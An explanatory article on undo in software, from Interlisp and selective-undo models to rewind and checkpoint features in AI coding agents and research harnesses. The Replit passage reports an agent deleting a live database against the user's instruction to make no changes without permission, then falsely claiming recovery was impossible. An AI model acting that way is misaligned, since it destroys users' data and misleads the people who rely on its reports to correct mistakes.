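# Undo in user interfaces and what it offers for reversing the actions of AI agents

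## What undo does and what it takes for granted

Undo is a command that returns the user's work in a computer program to the way it was before an earlier action. Nearly every program for writing or drawing has one, and people expect to find it in familiar places. Apple's *Undo and redo*, a page of guidance for app designers, lists the Edit menu, keyboard shortcuts and shaking the iPhone. Over some fifty years, designers have added related features such as the trash bin, version history and the "Are you sure?" confirmation dialog.

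Software makers now reuse undo mechanisms for agents. An agent is a language model that acts on files, programs or services by calling tools, often over many steps, and people will want to reverse some of its actions. Undo works so smoothly in a word processor that users seldom ask what it depends on. The question has practical importance for agents because some of the conditions that undo depends on may be missing.

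### Commands, states and histories

A command is an instruction from the user that changes the work, such as typing a word or deleting a paragraph. The state is the work as it stands at one moment, such as the current text of a document. The history is the list of commands so far, in order. Undo uses the history to restore an earlier state, and redo puts back what undo has just removed.

In *Reflections on Undo*, Mancini, Dix and Levialdi illustrate undo with a text editor in which the user types two words, presses undo and then redo. They use a model by Archer, Conway and Schneider, which separates everything the user did from the commands that produce the current text.

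| The user's action | Commands in force | Text on screen | Waiting for redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| types "hi" | type "hi" | hi | nothing |
| types "everybody" | type "hi", type "everybody" | hi everybody | nothing |
| undo | type "hi" | hi | type "everybody" |
| redo | type "hi", type "everybody" | hi everybody | nothing |

The left-hand column shows the full history from top to bottom. It only grows, because even the undo is added to it. The list of commands in force shrinks with the undo and grows again with the redo. While "everybody" is off the screen, the program has to store it so that redo can restore it. A program with undo therefore always holds more than the user sees, and Mancini and colleagues distinguish the state of the document from the full state of the system, which includes the records.

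How much a single undo removes depends on what the program counts as one command. Early versions of Microsoft Word counted every keystroke as one. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996) recall in *Alas I am Undone* that a user who accidentally typed over a selected passage had usually hit several keys before noticing, and undo reversed only the last of them. Word 5.1 grouped short runs of typing together, which came closer to what people mean by "the last thing I did".

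Undo is also a user's intention to recover a past situation, which they can carry out with any command that achieves it. For example, someone who drags a shape back to its old place has undone the move without using the undo command.

### Origins

Warren Teitelman, a computer scientist at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, built one of the earliest undo commands. He wrote in *History of Interlisp* (2008) that it first appeared in 1970 in BBN-LISP, the programming system that became Interlisp. Brown University's File Retrieval and Editing System, begun in 1968, is another candidate for the earliest system with undo.

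*Automated programmering* (Teitelman, 1972) describes a system that kept a history list of everything the user typed, together with its result and side effects. In one example, a user wants to strip a property from every member of a list called ELEMENTS but types ELTS, the name of a different list, so the command destroys information in the wrong list. Without undo, the user must reconstruct that information by hand, or return to the last backup and repeat all the useful work done since. With undo, the user types UNDO and then a short instruction to run the command again with the right name.

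The user could also undo an earlier operation without undoing the ones after it. Keeping the necessary records took time and memory, so programmers could use a version of a function without undo in places where the function ran very often. If one operation generated more undo information than a set limit, the system stopped and prompted the user to choose whether to continue saving it.

Early personal computers offered less. The Apple Lisa had a single level of undo and redo; Bill Atkinson, one of its developers, had pushed for more without success. Apple then made Undo the first command in the Macintosh's Edit menu. The Canon Cat, a computer for writing, had a dedicated Undo key. According to *Using the UNDO Key*, from the machine's manual, the key reversed only the previous operation, and pressing it again reversed the undo.

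Multi-level undo arrived in the 1980s, and Emacs and other editors on shared computers had it before personal computer software did. Word was late to add it. Version 5.1 could undo only the last editing action, and Word 6 raised the limit to 100.

### Repairing slips and exploring

People use undo to repair slips. Dix and colleagues attribute the need for it to the power of computers, which lets small actions have large effects. For example, someone who selects a whole document to change its font and then brushes the wrong key loses all the text. A program in which small actions had only small effects would avoid such accidents, but it would be tediously slow.

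People also use undo to explore. A writer cuts a paragraph to see whether the page reads better without it, knowing they may restore it. Teitelman also had this use in mind. A programmer could change a data structure, inspect it, undo the change, alter the program, and then switch between the two versions of the data with further undos. Thimbleby (1991) says undo makes people feel safer, which encourages them to try things out.

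Teitelman anticipated the complaint that tools like undo would promote sloppy habits. He replied that critics had said the same of interactive computing in general, and that users who don't have to foresee every consequence of an experiment usually concentrate better on the hard part of their problem. Dix and colleagues argue more specifically that if people who trust undo take more chances, an undo that works 99 per cent of the time can lead to losses that would never have happened without it. In their example from Word 5.1, a user who deleted some text and then switched to outline view found the undo command disabled. They argue from scenarios like this one and do not measure how much more risk people take. The effect is still plausible, and it requires only that some users rely on undo in a case it does not cover.

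### Inverses, checkpoints and compensation

An inverse is an action that exactly cancels the effect of another. If the user moved a shape three centimetres to the right, the inverse moves it three centimetres to the left, and the program can compute that from the command alone. Deletion is harder to reverse because the program can put the deleted words back only if it has kept them. According to the Interlisp manual from Xerox PARC, each command in the system's editor recorded the places it changed along with their original contents, and undo used that record to restore them.

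A checkpoint is a saved copy of a state to which a system can return. With checkpoints, the programmer does not have to work out an inverse for every command. Teitelman had considered this approach and thought it inadequate. Saving everything was slow and expensive, so people did it only before operations that looked dangerous, but operations that looked harmless also caused disasters. He added that even if copies were free, going back to one would discard the useful changes made after the mistake. Storage has become far cheaper since 1972, but returning to a checkpoint still discards those changes.

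Some effects cannot be exactly reversed, but a further action can make up for them, such as refunding a wrong charge or correcting a false announcement. This is called compensation. The textbook *Human-Computer Interaction*, by Dix, Finlay and colleagues, calls the general approach forward recovery, in which a person accepts the present state and works from there towards the desired one. For example, someone who sneezes while building a house of cards and knocks it down has to rebuild it.

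In *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint on the actions of AI agents, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) say that compensation requires a known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a bounded, knowable cost. The existence of a refund command does not prove that these conditions are met, and people may suffer harm before the refund arrives. The difference between compensation and exact reversal can also be small. In one of their database tests, deleting a newly created table left an empty internal table behind.

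### The five conditions

For an undo to succeed, there must be a record of the earlier state and the means and authority to restore it. No outsider can have already acted on the change, later work must survive the undo, and someone must notice in time that it is needed. The conditions on records, authority and outsiders follow Waghmare and Sufi's requirements for exact restoration.

After somebody wipes a diagram off a whiteboard, others can redraw it only if a colleague photographed it first. Waghmare and Sufi ask for a complete record, which may come from a version history or from a copy made before the action.

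A record of the old state is not enough to restore it. A teacher who enters the wrong grade may have the right one in a notebook, but only the registrar can change the entry once the term has closed. Under Waghmare and Sufi's definition, whoever acts must already be able to restore the old state without another person's intervention. An audit log can therefore show the old state to someone who has no way to restore it.

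Undo also can't reverse what people outside the system have done in response to an action. If a host sends an invitation with the wrong date and a guest books a train, the host can correct the invitation, but the guest still has the ticket. Waghmare and Sufi argue that exact restoration fails even earlier, as soon as an outsider has seen or received the changed state, since people who read a message before it was deleted may still know what it said. According to UC Irvine's *UNDO*, a set of design guidelines, people easily understand that actions with external effects are different, but have more trouble accepting that a purely local action, such as saving a file, is final.

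Later work means legitimate changes that anyone makes between a mistaken action and its reversal. Suppose two people share a shopping list. One crosses off half of it by mistake, the other adds eggs, and the first then fixes the mistake by copying out yesterday's version. The new list matches yesterday's exactly, but the eggs are missing. Waghmare and Sufi therefore test whether later work survives separately from whether the old state came back.

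Early formal models of undo covered only single-user systems, as Abowd and Dix (1992) observe in *Giving undo attention*, their study of shared editors. Prakash and Knister (1992) found that when two people have interleaved their changes in the same passage, it may make no sense to undo one person's changes without the other's. Keeping more records does not remove this difficulty.

Finally, undo helps only if someone notices the mistake while it can still be reversed. Thimbleby set two requirements for a useful undo, that the user knows about the mistake and that the user can reverse it. His example was the Macintosh, whose undo command worked as its designers intended but failed the first requirement because of the clipboard, which holds text between cutting and pasting and is normally out of sight.

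A word processor takes care of everything on this list except noticing the mistake. It records each edit as it happens. The user has the document open and may change it, nobody else has read the unsaved text, and a person who undoes a slip at once has no later work to lose. However, Dix and colleagues note that Word's undo could not reverse a save, and they would expect users to turn to backups for that. The user still has to notice the mistake, but this usually takes no effort because the wrong letters appear where the user is looking.

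### An agent prepares a release

With an agent, the person sets the task and the model chooses the actions. The model acts by writing a tool call, a request to a program that contains the tool's name and its arguments. A call to a file-editing tool, for example, might contain the file's location and the new text. The harness, which is the software around the model, checks the call against its permission rules, runs it, and adds the result to the context. The context is the text the model receives, including its instructions and the record of its earlier steps. The model produces the next call from that text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

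Permission rules govern what an agent may do. Waghmare and Sufi point out that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it. They propose a separate scheme that sorts tool calls by how far recovery is possible. The agent's context cannot replace a record of the earlier state either. It may show that the agent overwrote a file, but it does not contain the old contents if the agent never read them.

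Suppose a company asks an agent to prepare a product release. The agent edits a shared settings file, deletes a folder of old drafts, changes a price in a database and emails the new price to customers. A colleague then edits another line of the settings file. Later, the team discovers that the price is wrong and wants to restore everything to how it was before the agent began.

If the team restores a saved copy of the settings file, it loses the colleague's edit as well as the agent's. The team can recover the drafts only if the deletion left a copy somewhere. Someone with a record of the old price and permission to change it can correct the database with a single command, but customers may already have ordered at the wrong price. The email has already reached customers' inboxes, but the company can compensate by sending a correction or honouring the mistaken price.

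The team can't do any of this until someone notices the error. Every tool call succeeded, so no error message appeared, and a wrong price in the database looks like any other number. Only someone who knows the right price can spot the mistake, and that person may have been busy with something else while the agent worked.

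## Linear undo, history undo and agent checkpoints

The earlier states a user can return to after noticing a mistake depend on how the program keeps its history. Programs differ most in what they do with undone work when the user takes a new action.

### Linear undo step by step

Linear undo reverses the latest action first, and it can reverse an earlier action only after reversing everything done since. A program can implement it with a list of commands and a pointer that marks the current position. Each new command goes on the end of the list, and the pointer moves to it. Undo reverses the command at the pointer and moves the pointer back one place, while redo carries out the next command again and moves the pointer forward. Programmers call such a list a stack because commands come off it in the reverse of the order they were added.

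Suppose a user carries out five commands, A B C D E, and then undoes E and D. The work returns to its state after C, and the program keeps D and E for redo. If the user then carries out a new command, F, an ordinary editor discards D and E because F has taken their place after C. The list is now A B C F, with nothing left to redo. If D added a long paragraph, typing a single stray letter after the undo means the user can't restore that paragraph with redo.

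In Interlisp, by contrast, D and E stay available after F, according to *Undoing Actions in Collaborative Work* by Prakash and Knister. The user can redo D, which gives A B C F D, and can then redo E. However, the user cannot get back to the original A B C D E this way. They could undo F, but would then have to carry out D and E by hand.

A later model called Undo, Skip and Redo solves this by storing the history as a tree. F starts a new branch after C, while D and E stay on the old branch. The user can undo F and then redo D and E.

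### History undo

History undo gets the same result with a single list by adding each undo to that list as a new action. The text editor Emacs works this way. In the table, E⁻¹ stands for the inverse of E.

| The user's action | Ordinary editor | Interlisp model | Emacs |
|---|---|---|---|
| does A to E | A B C D E | A B C D E | A B C D E |
| undoes E, then D | A B C (redo: D, E) | A B C (redo: D, E) | A B C D E E⁻¹ D⁻¹ |
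| does F | A B C F (redo: nothing) | A B C F (redo: D, E) | A B C D E E⁻¹ D⁻¹ F |

If the Emacs user now presses undo, F disappears. A second press reverses D⁻¹, which brings D back, and a third brings back E. Each consecutive undo goes one step further back. Once the user does anything else, such as typing a character, their earlier undos become ordinary actions that later undos can reverse.

Prakash and Knister note that history undo lets the user return to any previous state still in the record. The drawback is that this can take more key presses. After F, a user of an ordinary editor who wants only A and B needs two presses, one for F and one for C. The Emacs user needs six, because undo removes F, brings back D and E, removes them again, and finally removes C.

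### Why undo cannot treat itself like other commands

No realistic program can follow the rule that any command followed by undo leaves things as though the user had done nothing, if the rule must also hold when the command is itself an undo. Mancini and colleagues give a short proof of this.

Take any state s₀ and any two commands, a and b. Command a leads to state s_a, and command b leads to s_b. Undo must return the user to s₀ in both cases. By the same rule, a second undo must cancel the first, so it must lead back to s_a in one case and to s_b in the other. But both times the second undo starts from s₀, and the same command in the same state can have only one result:

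s_a = undo(s₀) = s_b

Since a and b could be any commands, every command would have to do the same thing. The program could have at most two states, and all its commands would switch between them.

Mancini and colleagues argue that programs such as Word 5 and the Unix editor vi, in which a second undo reverses the first, only appear to follow the rule. This is their answer to the many people who object that they use a program that follows it. After the user types a word and undoes it, the document looks as it did before, but the program now also stores the word for the next undo, so the undo has not completely cancelled the typing.

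The proof also explains why one command cannot both undo itself and step further back. Suppose the user has typed "hi" and then "everybody", and has pressed undo once. The next press can bring back "everybody" or remove "hi", but not both. Word 5 and vi bring back "everybody". Editors with many levels of undo remove "hi", so they need a separate redo command to reverse an undo. Emacs needs only one command because the command's effect depends on what the user did just before.

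These differences matter to users because undo may not do what they intend. Mancini and colleagues cite experiments in which experienced Word users had great difficulty working out what undo would do in some situations, even though Word's undo was fairly simple.

### Storing inverses and storing checkpoints

A program that reverses commands one at a time needs to store only the information required to reverse each one, such as the three characters that a deletion removed. This takes very little space, however long the document is. Going back many steps takes more time, though, because the program has to reverse every command in between.

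An inverse also reverses only the effects that somebody thought to record. *A Temporal Model for Multi-Level Undo and Redo* (2000), by Edwards, Igarashi and colleagues, describes this problem in Flatland, an electronic whiteboard on which small programs react to what the user draws. One of these programs turns a pen stroke into a street by erasing the stroke and drawing two parallel lines. A history that contained only the user's stroke would omit the erasure and the two new lines.

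The Flatland team made each small program add its own changes to the history, and grouped those changes so that one undo removed the whole street. They decided against rebuilding earlier states by replaying the user's stored input, because the programs could do any amount of computing and a replay could therefore take arbitrarily long. Recording changes works as long as every program that changes the board does it.

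A checkpoint restores everything inside the area that the system copied, whichever program made the change, and nothing outside it. Apart from the loss of later work, the main drawback is the storage that the copies take up. In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) accept this drawback for an agent's long-term memory, the facts it keeps between conversations. Their system saves the whole memory after each write, so it can restore an old version without replaying the log of changes.

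### An agent has two states to restore

When a person undoes a change to a document, only the document goes back. With an agent, the harness can restore both the context and the environment, meaning the files, databases and services that the agent's tool calls have changed. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a checkpoint as a pair, d = (c, s), where c is the context and s is the state of the environment.

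If the harness restores the files but not the conversation, the context still describes edits that no longer exist. Google warns users of its coding agent Gemini CLI that they may need to tell the model about the change. If the harness restores only the conversation, the files contain edits that are missing from the context, and the agent may mistake its own half-finished work for the user's.

Coding tools differ in whether they restore files along with the conversation. In the command-line version of Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, *Rewind* returns to an earlier turn of the conversation and leaves the files alone. In the desktop version, *Checkpoints* restore both the conversation and the files. Claude Code and Gemini CLI let the user choose what to restore.

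### What the rewind functions save and omit

According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code creates a checkpoint each time the user sends a prompt. It keeps the file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint. The user can restore the code, the conversation or both.

Claude Code's checkpoints track the edits that the agent makes with its file-editing tools. Their main gap is that they do not track files modified by shell commands, which are text instructions telling the operating system to run a program. Agents use these commands to move files, install software and run scripts. The checkpoints also omit most edits by subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task. Rewinding usually does not reverse the user's manual edits either, unless they are in files that the agent also edited.

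The gap exists because a call to a file-editing tool names the file, so the harness can copy it first, but a shell command may start a script that changes hundreds of files without naming any of them. Like Flatland's history, the checkpoint is complete only if every change passes through software that records it.

Anthropic describes an exception in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A rewind can also remove a shell command's changes to a file if an editing tool has modified that file in the main conversation. A rewind may therefore undo only some of the changes made by shell commands. Suppose an agent renames a folder with a shell command and then edits a program to use the new name. A rewind restores the old program but leaves the folder with its new name, so the program can no longer find it.

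Gemini CLI has the same limit. Google states that rewinding undoes only changes made by the AI's edit tools, not manual edits or changes made through the shell tool. Another Google page, *Manage sessions and history*, compares the feature to Ctrl+Z, which is risky because people know Ctrl+Z from programs where it covers nearly everything they do to a document.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, takes snapshots of the agent's changes and advises users not to rely on them for manual edits. According to a reply in the company's forum thread *Cursor 3*, version 3 still takes a snapshot at every prompt that leads to code changes. A reply in another thread, *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, explains that the restore button is missing for cloud agents because their changes happen on a remote machine. In August 2025 one user reported, under the title *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently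 destroys change history*, that he could not reverse a restore even though the dialog box said he could. If his report is right, Cursor's restore lacked an equivalent of redo, which lets users reverse an ordinary undo.

According to GitHub, a rewind in its Copilot CLI, another command-line agent, returns the entire workspace to its earlier state, including files that shell commands changed. The other tools don't reverse those changes. But a Copilot CLI rewind also removes the user's own edits and deletes every file created since the snapshot, so a user who worked alongside the agent can lose more work than with the other tools.

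Docker's *Snapshots*, a feature of the company's agent software, records the working directory at each turn in a hidden repository, separate from the project's own version history. A whole-workspace snapshot like this covers files on disk, but not an email the agent has sent or a record it has changed in an online service.

### Agents that rewind themselves

In all these products a person chooses when to go back, whereas AgentRewind lets the agent choose. The harness saves the context and files before each model output. An agent that is stuck can ask to rewind, and the harness shows it a list of checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each one. The agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned, such as which explanation turned out to be wrong. The harness restores the files and context, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

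The harness copies the steps before the checkpoint from a log instead of rerunning them. It restores only the files in the workspace, so if the agent paid a bill after the checkpoint, the payment stands and the agent may pay the bill again.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program checked the requirements in order and described only the first one the work failed to meet. A run failed if the agent got stuck on the same requirement five times in a row. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, agents that could only continue from where they were completed 62.2 per cent of the tasks, and agents that could rewind completed 87.8 per cent. The success rate also rose in two other harnesses, from 58.5 to 81.7 per cent and from 67.1 to 82.9 per cent.

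One task shows why returning to an earlier state can work better than repairing the damage. The agent had to fix a library for astronomical image files and then catalogue a collection of files without changing the six that had been deliberately broken. In each run the agent, here using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, started the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the broken files with valid ones.

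- The agent that could only continue made new broken files, but their contents differed from the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements.
- An agent that started again from the beginning after each failure got the originals back but lost its repairs to the library. It tried 26 times and ended with eight requirements met.
- The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before the cataloguing, with its repairs intact and a note about the harmful setting, and met all ten.

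However, the tasks suited the method, because many involve ordinary operations that the tools cannot reverse, such as deleting a column from a database. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, the gain was much smaller, from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent. The agent also received a message from the checking program every time something was still wrong. An agent preparing a product release would usually get no such message about a wrong price.

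### What an agent forgets

A writer who presses undo still remembers what they tried and why it failed. An agent's memory of the task is in its context, so rolling back the context removes both the mistake and the reason for undoing it. Google says the model "loses all memory of the interactions that were removed".

Zhuang and colleagues measured how much this matters by switching off parts of their system one at a time.

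| What the harness did | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| restored files and context, and added the note | 87.8% |
| restored files but left the context as it was | 65.9% |
| never rewound | 62.2% |
| restored files and context without the note | 51.2% |
| restored the context but left the files as they were | 43.9% |

Agents that rewound without a note did worse than agents that never rewound. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to lost information and a greater risk of repeating failed decisions. The experiment's settings probably made repetition more common. The model always chose the most likely next piece of text, so the same context would tend to produce the same mistake. Five failures in a row on one requirement ended the run.

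When the harness restored the files but left every earlier step in the context, the agents did only 3.7 percentage points better than those that never rewound. The researchers attribute this small gain to the abandoned steps and conclusions interfering with later decisions. The agents did best when the harness removed the details of the failed attempt and kept a short summary of what they had learned from it.

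That account must contain only what is still true after the rollback. If an agent in a simulated house finds a key in a drawer and picks it up, a rollback puts the key back. "The key is in the drawer" is still true, but "I have the key" is now false. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built around this distinction. The harness keeps a separate memory containing the goal, facts about the environment, earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. The memory leaves out the agent's current situation, which comes from the restored checkpoint.

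Their harness also leaves less of the choice to the agent. The agent can ask for a rollback and give a reason, but a separate call to the same model reviews the request. The reviewer also inspects the work at intervals, in case the agent has not noticed it is stuck. After approval, the harness looks for the latest checkpoint where rolling back would remove the cause of the failure, so the agent loses as little good work as possible.

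Yu and colleagues tested rollback and reflection separately and together on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, with the model DeepSeek-V3. An agent with no recovery method succeeded in 67.89 per cent of the tasks. Rollback alone raised this to 69.37 per cent, and reflection alone to 70.48 per cent. Using both raised it to 76.75 per cent, an increase more than twice the sum of the separate gains. Across three benchmarks and three models, the full method beat the best competing method's average by 3 to 7 percentage points.

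Rewinding without keeping a lesson lowered success on Zhuang and colleagues' engineering tasks but raised it slightly on ScienceWorld. In both studies, restoring the earlier state worked far better when the harness also kept the lesson.

A person can supply the lesson instead. When a Claude Code user restores the conversation, the old prompt reappears in the input field, and the user can add a warning before resending it. This works if the user followed closely enough to know what went wrong. An agent working alone depends on the harness to carry the lesson over. People also forget, and someone who returns to last month's version of a report may not remember why they abandoned it.

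Some rollbacks are meant to make the agent forget. ChronoMem deals with long-term memories that contain mistakes or false information planted by an attacker. After the rollback, the agent should answer as if it had never received any information from after the restored point. If the agent kept a note about what it had learned, the note could bring the false information back. A harness therefore has to distinguish requests to retry a failed attempt from requests to remove something the agent should never have learned.

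### Applications that the harness cannot copy

Many agents work in other companies' applications, such as calendars and chat programs, where the harness cannot save or restore the full state. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a system for agents that operate such applications through the screen, as a person would. For each fact that matters, the user sees the value they want, the value the application currently shows, and whether the fact must stay unchanged. A separate model call checks new screenshots, so the system does not rely on the agent's report that it has finished.

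TaskVM sorts the agent's actions into three kinds. Clearing a draft text field is reversible. Sending a wrong notification is "compensatable", because a cancellation message can make up for it. Completing a payment is irreversible. When the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM first shows which steps it can reverse and which effects will remain. It then reverses or compensates for actions by operating the applications again, so recovery can fail like any other task the agent performs.

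In a test with 36 tasks, TaskVM met all the requirements in 21, compared with 18 for an agent that used the same model directly. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long. It restored an earlier state in four of six trials. The comparison agents, which had no restore command, failed all eight of their restoration trials. These trials are too few to show much about how reliable the command is.

Yang and colleagues also asked 37 people to supervise an agent through TaskVM and through an ordinary chat window. Both interfaces replayed the same recorded agent behaviour. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat. Eleven people used rollback with TaskVM and two with chat. But participants' own corrections succeeded equally often, in 18 of 35 scored attempts with each interface.

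### The Replit case

An agent can also be wrong about whether recovery is possible. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent of Replit, an online programming service. The agent deleted the contents of his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes without permission. When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent replied that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that recovery was impossible. He tried the rollback anyway and reported on the social network X that it had worked.

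Replit had kept a record of the earlier state, and Lemkin knew that something was wrong and could restore the data. He could still have lost it by believing the agent. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, later wrote that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation and that the company would make it search that documentation. He also announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones.

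The backups were stored outside the agent's context, so the agent had no sound basis for saying they did not exist. A harness can avoid this error by looking up the available checkpoints and showing them directly to the user, as coding agents' rewind menus do.

Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* now lists database contents among the things each checkpoint preserves, along with project files and the agent's conversation. The user chooses whether a rollback includes the database. According to Replit, users can also roll forward to a later checkpoint. Someone in Lemkin's position can therefore test an agent's claim that recovery is impossible by trying the rollback, and return to the later checkpoint if it does not help.

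## Selective undo and work done after the mistake

Rewinding to a checkpoint undoes everything done after it, including useful work. Selective undo reverses a chosen action and leaves later ones in place. People want it when they discover a mistake after they or their colleagues have done more work. It is much harder to build than linear undo, because later actions may have moved, changed or deleted what the mistake affected.

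### Why a stored inverse stops working

Suppose a user changes "cat" to "cats" and then to "the cats". They now want to remove the "s" but keep "the". When they typed the "s", the program stored the inverse operation as "delete the character at position 3", counting from zero.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | c | a | t | | | | | |
| After the first edit | c | a | t | s | | | | |
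| After the second edit | t | h | e | (space) | c | a | t | s |

The stored inverse would now delete the space at position 3 and produce "thecats". The new word pushed the "s" four places to the right, so the program has to change the inverse to "delete the character at position 7".

If somebody deleted the word "cats" in the meantime, shifting the position does not help, because the "s" that the undo would delete no longer exists. The program can refuse the undo or do nothing, but if it deletes whatever is now at the calculated position, it damages unrelated text.

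An inverse can also give a strange result when it still has something to act on. Prakash and Knister, in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems* (1994), give the example of a circle with a radius of 6. A user doubles the radius to 12 and then sets it to 4. If they undo the doubling by halving the radius, they get 2, a size the circle never had. If they undo both actions, the radius returns to 6 when they undo the later action first, but ends at 12 when they undo the doubling first.

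### The script model

The script model treats the history as a script and runs it again without the unwanted action. The program returns to the state before that action and repeats everything that came after it, so it doesn't need to adjust any inverse. In the example, it goes back to "cat", skips the "s" and adds "the", which gives "the cat".

Archer, Conway and Schneider explored this model in 1984 for a program-code editor. In the same year, Vitter published Undo, Skip and Redo, in which the user performs the steps by hand. To remove B from the history A B C D, the user undoes D, C and B, skips B, and redoes C and D. Myers, Lai and colleagues write in *Selective Undo Support for Painting Applications* (2015) that users must understand the history's structure deeply to do this correctly. Prakash and Knister note that in a shared document, other people may see their work briefly disappear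 for no apparent reason.

A later action can also have a different effect when the program repeats it. In a painting program, the paint bucket fills the connected area of similar colour around the point where the user clicks. Suppose someone paints a white shirt, fills it with blue, and later removes the shirt from the history. When the program repeats the fill, there is no shirt to contain it, so the blue spreads across the background.

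Some actions should not run again during a replay. Myers and colleagues point out that a painting program should not save the file each time it replays the script. Their undo history leaves out saving, which avoids the problem. An agent's history may contain emails and payments, and a harness that replayed it would have to skip these to avoid sending the emails and making the payments twice.

### The inverse model

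The inverse model leaves the history as it is and adds a new action that cancels the old one. Berlage, in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects* (1994), proposes doing this whenever the reversed command is meaningful in the current state. His mechanism uses only the command and the current state, not what happened in between. He argues that users find this more natural.

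Prakash and Knister use the circle to show the risk of ignoring what happened in between. Halving the radius is a perfectly valid command in the current state, but it does not give the user what they would have had without the doubling. Their own method therefore takes every intervening action into account. It requires the designer of the application to supply three functions:

- Conflict(A, B) determines whether B depends on A, so that the two cannot change places.
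- Transpose(A, B) changes their order and adjusts them so that the result stays the same.
- Inverse(A) produces the action that cancels A.

To undo an old action, the program copies the history from that action onwards. It then swaps the action with the one after it, again and again, until the action is last. With the history A B C, the steps are:

A B C → B′ A′ C → B′ C′ A″

The primes mark actions that Transpose has adjusted. Since A″ is now last, the program can run its inverse on the current document. This leaves the effect of B′ and C′, which is what the user would have had if they had never done A.

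In the "cats" example, A inserts "s" at position 3, and the next four actions insert "t", "h", "e" and a space at the front. Each swap moves the insertion of the "s" one place to the right, from 3 to 4, 5, 6 and 7. The inverse therefore deletes the character at position 7.

If the program reaches a conflict, it refuses the undo. Prakash and Knister's text editor treats two edits as conflicting if they affect the same or neighbouring characters, so deleting the word "cats" conflicts with adding its "s". The user can undo the addition only after undoing the deletion. The program removes actions that the user has already undone, along with their undos, from its copy of the history so that they don't block other undos.

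The circle shows how far the methods differ.

| Method | Radius after undoing the doubling |
|---|---|
| Run the stored inverse now | 2 |
| Replay the history without the doubling | 4 |
| Prakash and Knister's method | 4, because it refuses until the user undoes the later change |

An application's designer has to decide what counts as a conflict, which is often a matter of judgement. Prakash and Knister describe a case in which one person changes the abstract of a paper, and another reads it and then changes a different part of the text. The second change may depend on the first, although the two do not overlap. Prakash and Knister follow a principle from Abowd and Dix that a program should not prevent an undo if the user could get the same effect by ordinary editing. The program therefore lets users undo the first change, and they have to notice that the rest of the paper no longer fits.

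### What users expect from selective undo

Myers and colleagues interviewed nine frequent users of the image editor Photoshop and asked them to work for an imaginary indecisive boss, who kept requesting changes and then wanted an old one reversed. Participants prepared by putting parts of the picture on separate layers, which they could later hide or delete. When they had to reverse something they had not put on its own layer, they usually started over.

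After hearing what selective undo was, six of the nine said they would find it useful frequently or almost every day. The other three thought their layers and saved copies might already be enough.

The interviews also showed that people do not consistently expect either model. The researchers described a user who draws a star and makes copies of it. If the user then undid the drawing of the original, all nine participants expected the copies to stay, as in the inverse model. But if the user had recoloured the original before copying it and later undid the recolouring, eight of the nine expected the copies to change colour too, as in the script model. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most participants agreed that their preference depended on the situation.

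The team then built Aquamarine, a painting program that uses the script model. Its history panel lists every action with a checkbox, and clearing a checkbox removes that action from the picture. The panel highlights later actions that might conflict with a removed one. The team had considered asking the user to resolve each conflict, but had trouble identifying real conflicts without too many false alarms.

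All eight people who tried the program understood the checkboxes and wanted selective undo in Photoshop. They were also all surprised when the paint bucket flooded the background after they had removed the shape underneath. The study was informal, and the participants mostly drew random lines and shapes. It shows that people can understand selective undo and like the idea, but it did not measure whether they recover from mistakes faster or more accurately with it.

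Programmers may also want to remove an experiment from an hour ago and keep the repairs they have made since. *Supporting Selective Undo in a Code Editor* (Yoon and Myers, 2015) presents Azurite, an extension of the Eclipse programming environment that uses the inverse model and has the programmer choose how to resolve conflicts. An earlier paper on the tool, *Visualization of fine-grained code change history*, describes a timeline on which a programmer can move a marker to see how a piece of code looked at any point. This helps with a practical difficulty of selective undo, finding the right action among hundreds of small edits.

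### Whose last action?

When several people edit the same document, even "the latest action" is ambiguous. Suppose Ann makes a change, and two colleagues make changes elsewhere before she presses undo. Prakash and Knister say that users in this position usually expect undo to reverse their own last action. Ann may not know that her colleagues have changed anything. The program needs selective undo to reverse only her change, because it is no longer the latest one.

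Choudhary and Dewan, in *A General Multi-User Undo/Redo Model* (1995), argue instead that colleagues should be able to undo each other's commands, just as they can carry out commands on each other's behalf. In their basic model, undo reverses the last command anyone made. This can go wrong when people work at the same time. In one example, a user notices an accidental change to the total in a shared budget, but a colleague hides another field just before the user presses undo. The undo would bring back the hidden field and leave the total wrong.

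Choudhary and Dewan therefore let the user mark the command they want to reverse. The system undoes everything back to that command, skips it, and restores the later commands, as in the script model. It does not check whether any later command depended on the skipped one.

A program can also select which actions to undo by where they were made or which object they changed. Emacs can undo the latest change within a selected region of text. In *Object-based Linear Undo model* (1997), Zhou and Imamiya give each object in a drawing its own undo history, so a user can reverse the last change to one rectangle without affecting the others. If a command changed several objects together, the program prompts the user to choose whether to undo those changes together.

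Yu (2016), in *Introducing Selective Undo Features in a Collaborative Editor*, writes that after nearly three decades of research, collaborative editors still had no practical support for selective undo. The paper presents an implementation for Emacs.

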